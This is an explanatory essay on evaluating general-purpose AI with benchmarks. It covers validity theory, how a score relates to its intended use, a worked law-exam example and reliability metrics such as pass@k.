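# Evaluating general-purpose AI for particular uses: why a measure that fits one purpose can mislead for another

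## Proxy measures and general-purpose systems

A proxy measure is a quantity people measure because they think it indicates another quantity, the target, that is harder to measure. Doctors take a patient's blood pressure partly because it indicates the risk of a stroke. In artificial intelligence, the usual proxy is a test score. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and companies and governments act on them, though they want to know how well the model will do a certain job or what harm it could help someone do. A score can be a good guide to one of these and a poor guide to the other. The problem is worse for general-purpose systems because people use one model for thousands of purposes, most of which the test's writers did not have in mind.

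### One score and three readers

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 hard questions in more than a hundred academic subjects. One question is about the tendons around a small bone in a hummingbird's tail, and another is about the closed syllables in a verse of the Psalms. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports that OpenAI's o1 scored highest among the models that took the whole exam, with 8.0 percent of its answers correct. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53 percent, according to The Decoder's article *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*.

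A researcher who tracks progress compares the two scores. For this purpose, the exam and its grading must stay the same from year to year, and the models must not have learned the answers in training, but the exam doesn't have to resemble anyone's work. (The exam's makers keep a private set of questions to detect whether models have learned the answers.) The researcher also has to know how the questions were selected. A contributor's question advanced only if several leading models of the time failed on it, so the scores of early 2025 were low partly by design, and the climb to 53 percent is not a simple measure of how much models have improved.

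Suppose a law firm wants a model to review contracts. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token (the fragment of text by which developers bill) as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and scored about seven points higher on the exam. Whether the higher score justifies the price depends on how closely scores on questions about subjects such as hummingbirds and Hebrew correlate with the quality of contract reviews, which the exam's makers did not set out to test.

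The firm also needs to know what a finished review will cost, which it can't tell from the price list alone. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives an example from later versions of the two models. Fable 5.2 again cost twice as much per token as the cheaper model, now Opus 5.5. But on a coding test, Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 a task and scored nearly the same as Opus 5.5 at its most thorough setting, which averaged $12.82. At its own most thorough setting, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 a task and scored lower than it had at a cheaper setting.

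An official who has to judge a risk reads the 53 percent with another question in mind, such as whether the model could help someone build a weapon or carry out long projects without supervision. The exam's makers offered it as a common reference point for "scientists and policymakers". But they excluded open-ended questions and questions about weapons of mass destruction, and they wrote that a high score would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

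Fable 5 has filters that pass some requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to the older Opus 4.8. The tests ran with these filters on, so some of the 53 percent may come from Opus 4.8. That suits the law firm, which would be buying the product as tested. The official may care more about the underlying model, which Anthropic also offers without the extra filters as Claude Mythos 5.

One organisation can have several of these interests at once. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from public code projects, partly to help decide whether its models had reached the "Medium" level of autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) warned that the problems covered only a narrow part of that risk level and should be used alongside other tests. According to OpenAI's *Why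 SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), developers across the industry then adopted the score as a measure of progress and a standard figure in launch announcements. Such a warning is easily left out when the score is reported in a launch table.

### The terms

The law firm's target is how often the model's contract reviews would be right, and the exam score is a candidate proxy measure. A *use*, or purpose, is any application or decision that someone wants a score to inform, so the firm's contract review and the official's judgement of risk are both uses. A *deployer* is an organisation that puts a model to a particular use, whether or not it helped develop the model.

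A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items and a metric that people use to compare systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds that a community of researchers must have adopted it as a shared basis for comparison. Humanity's Last Exam meets this condition, but a set of forty old contracts that a law firm partner uses to try out a new model does not, even though it may well be the better test for the firm.

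The *metric* is the rule that turns a system's answers into a number. On Humanity's Last Exam, it is the percentage of correct answers. The choice of metric can determine which system ranks first. AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, has two metrics. Franzen noted that Opus 5.5 came out slightly ahead of Fable 5.2 when the models were compared head to head, while Fable more often met the test's written requirements.

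A set of scores gives both a *level*, which is the score itself, and a *ranking*, which is the order of the systems by score. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code changes are good enough for a real open-source project to accept, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1. A team that has already decided to buy one of the three mostly needs the ranking, though it should note that Carbon ran at a lower effort setting than Fable. If the team is deciding whether to accept Fable's changes without reading them, it needs the level, and 49.1 percent is a clear reason not to.

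Some targets, such as reasoning or intelligence, can't be observed directly, so testers have to infer them from answers. An ability or trait of this kind is called a *construct*. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two claims that someone might make from a model's mathematics scores. One is that the model can serve as a calculator, which concerns its accuracy at arithmetic, and a tester can measure that by counting correct answers. The other is that the model is intelligent. Intelligence is a construct, so solving many olympiad problems doesn't settle the claim without a further argument about what intelligence involves. A score's *validity* is how well the evidence supports a given interpretation or use of it.

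A *general-purpose model* is one that people can apply to a wide range of tasks, many of which its developer did not foresee. A face recognition system, by contrast, has a fixed purpose and is useful only when given a picture of a face. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, compared existing definitions while the European Union was drafting its AI Act and found that all of them depended on the number of different things a system can do. One of their examples is AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on the language model GPT-3. The game's makers had given the model a single purpose, but players could use the right prompts to make it do other things GPT-3 could do.

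### How testing moved away from use

Early benchmarks closely resembled the work that computers were bought to do. In the 1960s and 1970s, buyers ran benchmark programs to choose between competing machines. The programs imitated the jobs buyers needed done, such as file management and word processing.

Speech and language research adopted benchmarks after a funding crisis. In 1969 John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, published a letter accusing the field of speech recognition of relying on glamour and deceit. He complained that its researchers built elaborate systems from which nobody learned anything definite. According to *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the researcher who did most to find a way out of the crisis, the letter and an earlier report on machine translation by a committee Pierce chaired halted most American research in both fields. Jelinek's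 group at IBM compared rival algorithms on the same training and test material, using a fixed, automatic metric. In 1986 Charles Wayne brought the idea to DARPA, the US defence research agency, where research groups competed on shared data. At first many of them complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But funders could now see gradual progress, and newcomers had a clear task and the means to attempt it.

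This way of working became known as the Common Task Framework. It needs training data that anyone can get, competitors who all attempt the same task, and a referee who scores their entries. The early tasks were narrow and practical. In speech recognition, for example, a tester could play recordings to a system and count the words it got wrong, and someone dictating letters wants few such errors. The microphone or accent might differ between the test and the office, but the score was clearly relevant to the job.

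ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that appeared in 2009, was used for the narrow task of naming the object in a picture, often down to the breed of dog. But its creators described the collection as "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world", and people came to cite rising scores as evidence of progress towards general-purpose AI. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) came to be used in the same way for language. It consisted of a handful of English tasks on sentences and pairs of sentences, which its creators had chosen from about 30 proposals by colleagues. By 2021 Microsoft was describing a better-than-human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, as a milestone on the way to general AI. Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can support such a broad interpretation.

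ImageNet was nonetheless very good for a different purpose, comparing methods. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt credits it with supporting steady improvements in image recognition for nearly a decade. At the time, researchers mostly used benchmarks to tell whether one way of training a network was better than another, and the networks themselves did not have to be used outside the laboratory. Now the models being scored are the ones people use. Salaudeen and colleagues observe that readers treat the scores as a proxy for real-world usefulness, often without enough evidence that higher-scoring models are more useful.

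Language models widened the gap between what tests measure and what people use the systems for. Developers train them on web-scale data, very large collections of text or images gathered from the internet with little manual selection, so an outside tester seldom knows whether the test questions were in the training data. And since users can prompt a language model to attempt almost anything, there is no obvious single task to test. Testers responded with broad sets of tests. One, MMLU, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and Hardt remarks that chief executives now recite their company's result to shareholders. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which Fable 5 topped in June 2026, went further and combined ten evaluations into one number. No one's job consists of those ten evaluations, so readers have to work out how the number relates to their own work.

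### Three gaps between a test and a use

A metric may not reflect how serious different errors are in a particular use. Accuracy, for example, counts all errors equally. In contract review, a model that flags a harmless clause wastes a few minutes of a lawyer's time, while one that overlooks an unlimited liability could ruin the client. Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in which of these errors they make. The accuracy needed also depends on the use. Raji and colleagues quote the machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80 percent might be enough for a botanist classifying irises, but anyone about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99 percent or more.

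The test data may not match the *conditions of use*, meaning the inputs, people, tools, stakes and surroundings that a system meets at work. *Humanity's Last Exam* accepted only precise, unambiguous questions with answers that are easy to check. A client's question to a law firm often has none of these qualities, and working out what the client is really asking is part of the job. Tools can also make a large difference. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 2.7 percent of the problems in one version of SWE-bench with an early piece of software around it, and 28.3 percent with a better one. A deployer whose set-up differs from the tester's may therefore get very different performance from the same model.

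People may also use a general-purpose model in ways that nobody knew of when the test was made. This is rarely a problem with a fixed-purpose system, since someone testing face recognition can collect pictures from the building where the cameras will hang. A general-purpose model has no single setting from which to collect test cases. Uuk and colleagues mention O*NET, a catalogue of occupations that lists some 19,500 tasks. If each test covered one task, even several hundred tests could cover only a small part of the catalogue, and people will also find uses that no catalogue lists yet.

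A score may still be a good guide when there is a gap between the test and the intended use. The models that do best on exam questions may also review contracts best, though how often this happens is an empirical question. It helps to know what kind of gap it is, because some are much more expensive to fix than others. A firm that knows what its errors cost can often rescore answers it already has. If the test data are wrong for its conditions, it has to collect new items and pay someone to mark them. If nobody has thought of a use yet, there is nothing to rescore or collect. The developer can only guess which abilities will matter in many uses and test those, leaving the remaining testing to whoever finds the use.

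## Stating what a score is supposed to show

The law firm should write down in one sentence what it wants to conclude from the score before it picks a metric or collects old contracts. "The model is good at law" is too vague, because nobody could say what evidence would count against it. A better claim is "Of the two models we can afford, the one with the higher exam score will overlook fewer risky clauses in our supplier contracts." This specifies the systems, the task and the error that matters, and it requires only that the exam rank the two models correctly. The claim may well be false, but the firm can test it.

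Psychologists and educational testers have argued for most of a century about when a conclusion like this is legitimate. AI researchers have recently adopted much of that debate, including its central disagreement.

### Does validity belong to the test or to its use?

Early testers treated validity as correlation. They considered a test of clerical aptitude valid if the people who scored well on it turned out to be good clerks. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". Children's shoe sizes correlate with their reading ability because both increase with age, so Guilford's rule, taken literally, would make shoe size a valid measure of reading ability.

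"One does not validate a test," Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955, "but only a principle for making inferences." *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes this passage because it also applies to AI benchmarks. People draw many inferences from the same score, and some can be valid while others are not. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed the idea into what is now the dominant view, and the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education adopted it in their joint testing standards. On this view, validity belongs to an interpretation or use of the scores, so the same reading test might be valid for finding pupils who need help but invalid for judging their teachers.

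Kane's version, the argument-based view, has two parts. In the first, the interpretation or use argument, the tester states the intended conclusion and every assumption needed to reach it from the score. In the second, the validity argument, the tester checks whether those assumptions hold. Kane compares the assumptions to the spans of a bridge. Sound spans can't make up for one that fails, so a tester should put the most effort into checking the weakest assumption.

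Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, defend a much simpler account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because heat makes mercury expand, regardless of how anyone uses the measurement. The shoe gauge isn't a valid reading test, however strong the correlation, because reading ability doesn't affect foot size.

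Borsboom and colleagues thus return to treating validity as a property of the test. For them, whether a test is valid is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's argument, whereas for Kane validity comes in degrees and can change as evidence arrives. Messick and Kane also think a tester must consider what happens when people act on the scores. On the causal account, those consequences are important to how a test is used, but separate from whether it measures the attribute.

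Suppose that, among today's models, law-exam scores predict the quality of contract reviews very well. A follower of Kane could call the firm's inference valid. A follower of Borsboom would answer that the firm has a useful predictor but has not yet shown that the exam measures legal reasoning. A useful predictor is enough for the firm's purpose, but it doesn't establish that the model reasons like a lawyer. That claim is about an attribute, and it is false if the model lacks the attribute, however strong the correlations are.

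The causal question can matter to the firm too. Perhaps models do well at both tasks only because their developers could afford to train them on many exam questions and contracts. If so, the correlation will no longer hold once a developer buys only the exam questions.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat the two accounts as complementary. In their view, Borsboom's account is about what exists to be measured, and Kane's is about how to justify a conclusion from a score. They build on Kane's because readers of benchmark scores usually need justification.

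### Adequacy for a purpose

Philosophers of science have reached a similar position by thinking about simulations of things like climate and storms. Scientists usually know that such a model is partly false because they simplified it on purpose, so there is little point in testing whether it is true. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that they should instead test whether it is adequate for a particular purpose.

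She distinguishes two senses of "adequate". A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a model of storm surges, the local rises in sea level that hurricanes cause. The model is adequate for a type of use if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, using it in their usual way and in the usual conditions, would nearly always predict correctly whether the water will pass a dangerous level in the next 48 hours. One correct forecast wouldn't show this, because it could be luck. Similarly, a sales demonstration in which an AI model reviews one contract perfectly is evidence about a single instance, but the firm wants to know whether the model is adequate for that type of use.

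Parker also lists what has to fit together: the model, the thing it represents, the user, the method, the circumstances and the purpose. A model with very accurate equations can still fail to explain anything if they are too complex for its users to follow. Planners in the Rhine delta needed a water model fast enough for them to test many policies within a five-year programme, so they judged its speed as well as its accuracy. By the same reasoning, a language model could be adequate for a senior lawyer who notices when it invents a precedent and inadequate for a trainee who doesn't.

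Climate scientists have put this into practice. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some climate models less weight, or dropped them, when estimating future warming but not when estimating certain other variables.

People often can't test a model directly in the use that matters. For example, directly testing a simulation of how radioactive material would drift from a nuclear reactor would require a leak. Scientists instead test the simulation on other materials in other places, and Parker warns that success on simple terrain may be only weak evidence about a reactor surrounded by hills. Nearly all AI benchmarks are indirect tests in this sense, because the questions differ from the work the model will be used for and come from different people than its eventual users.

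Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard for evaluating data when one group produces the data and another uses them. AI benchmarks are also made by one group and used by another. The people who assemble a law exam for language models don't know that a particular firm will use it to choose software, and it would be unfair to judge their work against every purpose somebody later finds for it. But the firm knows its own purpose, so it can still ask whether the score is adequate for it. The firm will need help from the exam's makers, since it had no control over how they chose the questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore want benchmark makers to stay in close contact with users and publish their design choices.

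### Four steps and five inferences

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's procedure to machine learning benchmarks. A reader of a score first defines the intended inference, then specifies the conditions under which it would be valid, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and limits the inference to what the evidence supports. The narrower inference may need another round of these steps. Limiting the inference is easy to neglect because critics of a benchmark tend to stop once they find a condition that fails, even though the score can often still support a more modest conclusion.

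Most conclusions people draw from benchmarks consist of several smaller inferences, and Freiesleben and Zezulka identify five that recur.

| Inference | What it concludes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would do about as well on new items of the same kind | The items are independent of the model; they are independent draws from one distribution; there are enough of them |
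| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up on related problems and data; scores on one metric are informative about scores on others |
| Conceptualization | It would do about as well at the task as people understand it, such as "image classification" | The test problem captures the task; the data represent the task's categories; the metric reflects success at it |
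| Predictability | No model could do much better than the best one tested | The models are diverse and the dataset is large; the data include the relevant information |
| Decision | Someone should act on the score in a certain way | The rule for acting reflects what the outcomes are worth; it is fair across groups; it has no harmful effects on the wider system |

These conditions are sufficient, and weaker ones may do in a particular case. Only generalization reduces to a formula. The *empirical error* is the model's average error on the items in the test:

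$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $D_e$ is the set of test items and $|D_e|$ is the number of items. Each item has a question $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$, and the metric $\ell$ compares the model's answer $f(x_i)$ with the correct one. If $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, a model that gets 85 percent of the items right has an empirical error of 0.15.

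The *expected error* is what the tester would like to know:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

$X$ and $Y$ are now a question and answer drawn at random from the distribution that the test items came from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution, so the expected error is the model's error on an unlimited supply of such questions. If the three generalization conditions hold, then by the law of large numbers the empirical error gets close to the expected error as the number of items grows.

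The mathematical guarantees don't extend to other kinds of questions. Answering those requires extrapolation, which rests mainly on evidence from other tests, and conceptualization, which rests mainly on argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka work through both for ImageNet. About a fifth of its images could plausibly take more than one label, but each has only one officially correct answer. The ImageNet competition compensated by giving models five guesses, so a model could answer "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer and get full marks. Error rates vary a lot from one image collection to another, but the order of the models mostly holds, so Freiesleben and Zezulka limit the conclusion to rankings.

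Their example of predictability comes from sociology. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers tried to predict six outcomes in the lives of 15-year-olds, such as school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. The data came from interviewers' visits to more than 4,200 families over 15 years. Researchers submitted 160 models, and all did badly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for a parent's layoff.

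The poor predictions may reflect the limits of the data rather than any inherent unpredictability in life outcomes. The models were diverse enough, but the dataset had three times as many variables as families and left out things that mattered. When researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, they found that one child's unexpectedly good grades owed much to a strong network of people outside the immediate family, which the survey hadn't recorded. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that predictions from the data researchers typically have are very likely to be poor. Similarly, a low benchmark score, such as GPT-4's first result on SWE-bench, isn't proof of what AI can't do.

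### Starting from the claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka begin with the conclusion someone wants to draw. Salaudeen and colleagues also let the reader start from an existing score and ask which claims it can support, because, they argue, nobody can build a tailored test for every claim. They first ask whether the claim concerns a construct, such as reasoning, or a *criterion*, which a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook algebra problems. Then they ask whether the test measured that same thing.

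The answers determine which kinds of evidence matter most. The tester always has to check whether the items cover the relevant content and whether the result holds in other settings. If the test measured one criterion and the claim is about another, the tester also needs evidence that the first predicts the second. A claim about a construct requires the most evidence. Scores should agree with scores on other tests of the same construct and differ from scores on tests of other constructs, such as memory. Ideally, the tester would also have a worked-out theory of how the construct relates to other constructs and to observable behaviour. Psychologists call this a nomological network, and for AI systems it mostly doesn't exist yet.

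In a policy brief, Salaudeen and colleagues apply the framework to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, of which experts with doctorates answer only 65 percent correctly. They find that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions of this kind. It gives weaker support to the claim that a model can answer specialised scientific questions in general, because the test leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It gives little support to the claim that the model has general reasoning ability.

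The two frameworks overlap a good deal but suit different users. *Measurement to Meaning* allows a direct inference from one criterion to another. If olympiad scores reliably predict accuracy in a college algebra course, a tester can use them for that purpose without settling what mathematical reasoning is. This suits a deployer reading a launch table. Freiesleben and Zezulka include the predictability inference, which *Measurement to Meaning* lacks, and their list of conditions is more useful to someone designing a test.

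### A constructed example: one law-exam score, three uses

In this invented example, a model correctly answers 340 of 400 multiple-choice questions from past law exams, or 85 percent. Last year's model from the same developer got 78 percent, and a current rival gets 82 percent. A journalist wants to report progress, a law firm wants to choose a tool for reviewing contracts, and a legal charity wants to show that the model can safely advise the public.

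All three require generalizing from the 400 questions to similar ones. If the 400 were a random sample of law-exam questions, the 95 percent margin of error on the score would be about 3.5 percentage points, so the model's expected accuracy on such questions would probably lie between 81 and 89 percent.

**Reporting progress.** The journalist infers that the new model is better than last year's at law-exam questions. If the journalist treats the two scores as independent, the seven-point gain has a margin of error of a little over five points, so an improvement is likely but its size is uncertain. If the claim is limited to exam questions, it only has to meet the conditions for generalization.

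The argument is weakest on independence. Past exam questions circulate on the web with their answers, and the newer model trained later, so it had more chances to learn them and the problem doesn't cancel out when the two models are compared. The best remedy would be to give both models the next exam on the day it appears. Until then, the journalist can safely write that the score on published past questions rose by seven points. The claim that "AI is getting better at legal work" also depends on extrapolation and conceptualization, and the exam alone gives little evidence for either.

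**Choosing a contract-review tool.** The firm wants to infer that the model that scored 85 percent will review its contracts better than the rival that scored 82. It needs only the ranking, but the three-point gap is smaller than the margin of error on the difference, about five points, so even the models' order on exam questions is in doubt.

The firm also needs extrapolation from exam questions to contracts, which is the weakest part of its argument. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a handful of answers, one of them right. A sixty-page contract doesn't indicate which clause is dangerous, and the danger may be a missing clause. The good evidence that model rankings on ImageNet carry over to other image collections is not evidence about lawyers' work. Finally, the firm needs the decision conditions, which here mostly concern the price of each tool and the cost of its errors.

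The firm can get the evidence it lacks by drawing a random sample of contracts from its own files and having both models review them. That sample also meets the second generalization condition better than the exam does, because past exam questions are whatever the examiners happened to choose. After such a trial the exam score hardly matters, though it does support the more modest inference that both models were worth trying.

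**Advising the public.** The charity's inference depends on the level of the score, which must be high. If 10,000 people each asked a question as hard as those in the exam, the model would give about 1,500 of them a wrong answer. The score also counts a harmless slip the same as an error that makes someone miss a court deadline.

All the conditions from the firm's case apply here too, but the decision conditions are much more demanding. Fairness requires that the advice be about as good for tenants who write in a second language, or who live where the local law differs from the law in the exam, as for other tenants. Effects on the wider system also matter. People may stop going to an advice centre because the chatbot is quicker, and a flaw in the model can mislead everyone who asks the same question, whereas human advisers make different mistakes.

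The weakest point is conceptualization, since no member of the public takes part in the exam. Someone facing eviction may not mention the date on the notice because they don't know it matters, whereas an exam question would have given it. Parker would say that the user has changed, so the kind of model that is adequate has changed too. Adding more exam questions would shrink the margin of error but would not fix this problem.

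The exam is still relevant to the charity. A model that failed it would be a poor candidate for giving legal advice, so a high score removes one reason to reject the model. The charity could reasonably conclude from a high score that it can start a trial in which a qualified adviser checks each answer before it goes out.

### What benchmark makers write down

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often developers of language-model benchmarks state what their scores are supposed to show. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, with coverage mostly starting in 2018 or 2020 and ending in 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini, a small language model, left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the articles in their own areas, kept the 445 that introduced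 a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

Most of the articles (78.2 percent) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8 percent of these definitions to be contested. Researchers disagree, for example, about what "harmlessness" means. So only about 41 percent of the benchmarks had a definition that most people in the field would accept. Just over half of the articles (53.4 percent) presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 31.2 percent compared it with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, although this is the easiest of these checks and was enough to cast doubt on the three-point lead in the law-exam example.

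Sampling was often weak too. In 12.3 percent of cases, all the items came from sources that were easy to get, and in another 27.0 percent, some did. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how well it will do with larger numbers.

These figures are approximate. A second reviewer read 46 of the articles, chosen at random, and the two reviewers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which include some of the most influential. And it counts whether authors offered a justification, which doesn't establish whether the benchmark is good. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, generally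 valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics, despite several omissions, but they have doubts about using it as a test of logical reasoning.

On the argument-based view, even a perfect record would be of limited use, because the makers of a benchmark can justify only the interpretation they have in mind, not the one a law firm unknown to them might adopt.

### Is there time for all this?

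A practical objection is that AI changes too fast for this procedure. Testers have been trying to improve the validity of human intelligence tests for over a century, but a year-long validation study of an AI model may describe one that nobody uses by the time the study is finished. Anthropic, for example, released both Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 in 2026.

The objection is strongest against requiring every user of a score to complete every step before acting, which nobody seriously proposes. Writing down the inference takes minutes, and in the law-exam example that was enough to show that the charity's problem wasn't the size of the exam. When there isn't enough evidence, the user can also choose a less ambitious purpose. Parker makes this point about climate models, which may be inadequate for predicting the climate within set margins but still adequate for showing what could happen. Salaudeen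 and colleagues add that the evidence required should depend on the possible harm. They would accept light evidence for a claim about solving puzzles in a game, but would want strict tests and independent replication for one about medical triage.

The firm can also reuse much of this work when a new model comes out. Once it has checked that its sample of contracts represents its caseload and that its lawyers mark the reviews consistently, it can test the next model on the same contracts in an afternoon, provided it has kept them private. Evidence that exam scores correlate with how well models review contracts goes out of date sooner. If the correlation held among last year's models, the firm has to check from time to time that it still does.

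Sharing data would save more time, because outsiders could check a claim after the score is published without delaying publication. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that anyone who publishes a benchmark result should also publish the model's answer to each question and the test conditions. An average can't show whether a rise in scores comes from better models or from leaked questions, but the individual answers may help show which. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, a repository with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

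The objection is still partly right when evidence is slow to arrive. The charity may not learn for a year whether people who followed the model's advice kept their homes, and by then it will probably be using a different model. It can shorten the wait by having lawyers judge the advice as it is given, but their judgment is another proxy, and someone will have to check how well it predicts who gets evicted.

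## Choosing a metric that fits the cost of errors

An accuracy good enough for sorting irises is too low for choosing mushrooms to eat. Wagstaff (2012), in *Machine Learning that Matters*, took these examples from an archive of standard datasets and wrote that metrics such as accuracy have "the same range, but not the same meaning" from one task to the next. Researchers had competed for years to build the best iris and mushroom classifiers, with no visible effect on botany or mycology. At one leading conference in 2011, only one of the 148 papers that reported experiments interpreted its results in the context of the subject the data came from.

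A use can also require a lower level of performance than one would expect. Wagstaff praises a system that detects when a fetus is short of oxygen. It could have caught only half of the cases early enough for doctors to act, with a false alarm rate of 7.5 percent, but acting in time in those cases can prevent brain injuries and deaths.

Accuracy can also favour the wrong model because it weighs all errors equally. Suppose a law firm's contracts contain 1,000 clauses, 50 of them risky. One model misses 5 risky clauses and raises 95 false alarms, so its accuracy is 90 percent. Another misses 40 and raises 10 false alarms, so its accuracy is 95 percent, the same as that of a program that never flags anything. But the first model is better if missing a risky clause costs the firm more than about 2.4 times as much as checking a false alarm. In contract review it surely does, so the firm doesn't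 need to know the exact ratio.

### Several tries at the same task

A language model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, because its software normally picks each word partly at random. Testers therefore often run a task several times, and they need a rule for combining the results. Let $p$ be the chance that the model succeeds on one try, and suppose the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

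$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

because the only alternative is to fail $k$ times in a row. The chance of succeeding every time is

$$\text{pass}^k = p^k$$

Testers of code-writing models were already using the first metric when *τ-bench* (2024) introduced the second. τ-bench tests AI agents, models that act through software tools, by having them serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) says customer service suits this kind of test partly because the agent has explicit rules to follow, such as a refund policy, and a tester can measure whether it does.

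Suppose model A solves any task with probability 0.7 on each independent try, while model B solves the same 65 percent of tasks every time and never solves the rest. On a single try, A scores 70 percent on average and B scores 65. With five tries per task, A scores $1 - 0.3^5$, or 99.8 percent, if one success is enough, but only $0.7^5$, or 16.8 percent, if every try must succeed. B scores 65 percent under both rules because its result on a task never changes.

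A is the better choice for work that is easy to check. A programmer can run A's code against automatic tests, throw away what fails and ask again, and will nearly always have working code within five tries. This depends on the tests being good. If they accept all of A's correct programs but also one in ten of its wrong ones, about 4 percent of the programs they accept will be faulty.

B suits work where a later success can't make up for an error. If an agent cancels the wrong flight, it doesn't help the passenger that the agent would probably have got it right on the next try. B's failures are also predictable, so an airline can find out which requests B can't handle, send those to its staff and rely on B for the rest. Without that sorting, A can serve more passengers, even though B leads by 65 to 16.8 percent on success every time. If a thousand passengers each bring a different request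 once, A serves about 700 of them correctly and B about 650. Success every time is the right measure when the same requests keep coming back, or when one job needs many successes in a row.

Real models fall between A and B. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded on 61 percent of τ-bench's shop tasks in a single try and on 25 percent in all eight of eight tries, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). If its chance had been 61 percent on every task, the second figure would have been about 2 percent, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

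Among more recent models, the ranking can change a lot depending on the metric. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a set of 507 tasks in business software, and reports results over 20 tries at each task. Kimi-K3 scored highest for succeeding at least once, with 93.89 percent, but scored only 17.60 percent for succeeding all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 scored highest for succeeding all 20 times, with 47.53 percent. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on a single try, with 58.31 percent, but second for succeeding every time, with 46.89 percent. A company choosing by single-try scores would have ranked four models above Astra, at least three of which were less likely to succeed every time.

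Testers can't observe $p$ directly. They run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and estimate the chance of succeeding $k$ times out of $k$ as

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the tasks. If a model succeeds on 7 of 10 tries, there are 252 ways to pick five of those tries, and in 21 of them all five are successes, so the estimate for that task is 8.3 percent. (For a task with a true chance of 0.7, such estimates average out at the correct 16.8 percent, because other sets of ten tries will include eight or nine successes.) *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this works only if earlier tries leave the situation unchanged for later ones. If an agent cancels a booking on its first try, the tester has to restore the booking before the second.

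### When a wrong answer is worse than none

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes deducting points for wrong answers, with the size of the deduction based on how confident a model should be before it answers.

Suppose a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and abstaining scores zero. A model that has a probability $c$ of being right can expect $c - (1-c)\lambda$ points from answering. This is more than zero when

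$$c > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Call the right-hand side $t$, the confidence above which answering is worthwhile. Solving for the penalty gives

$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

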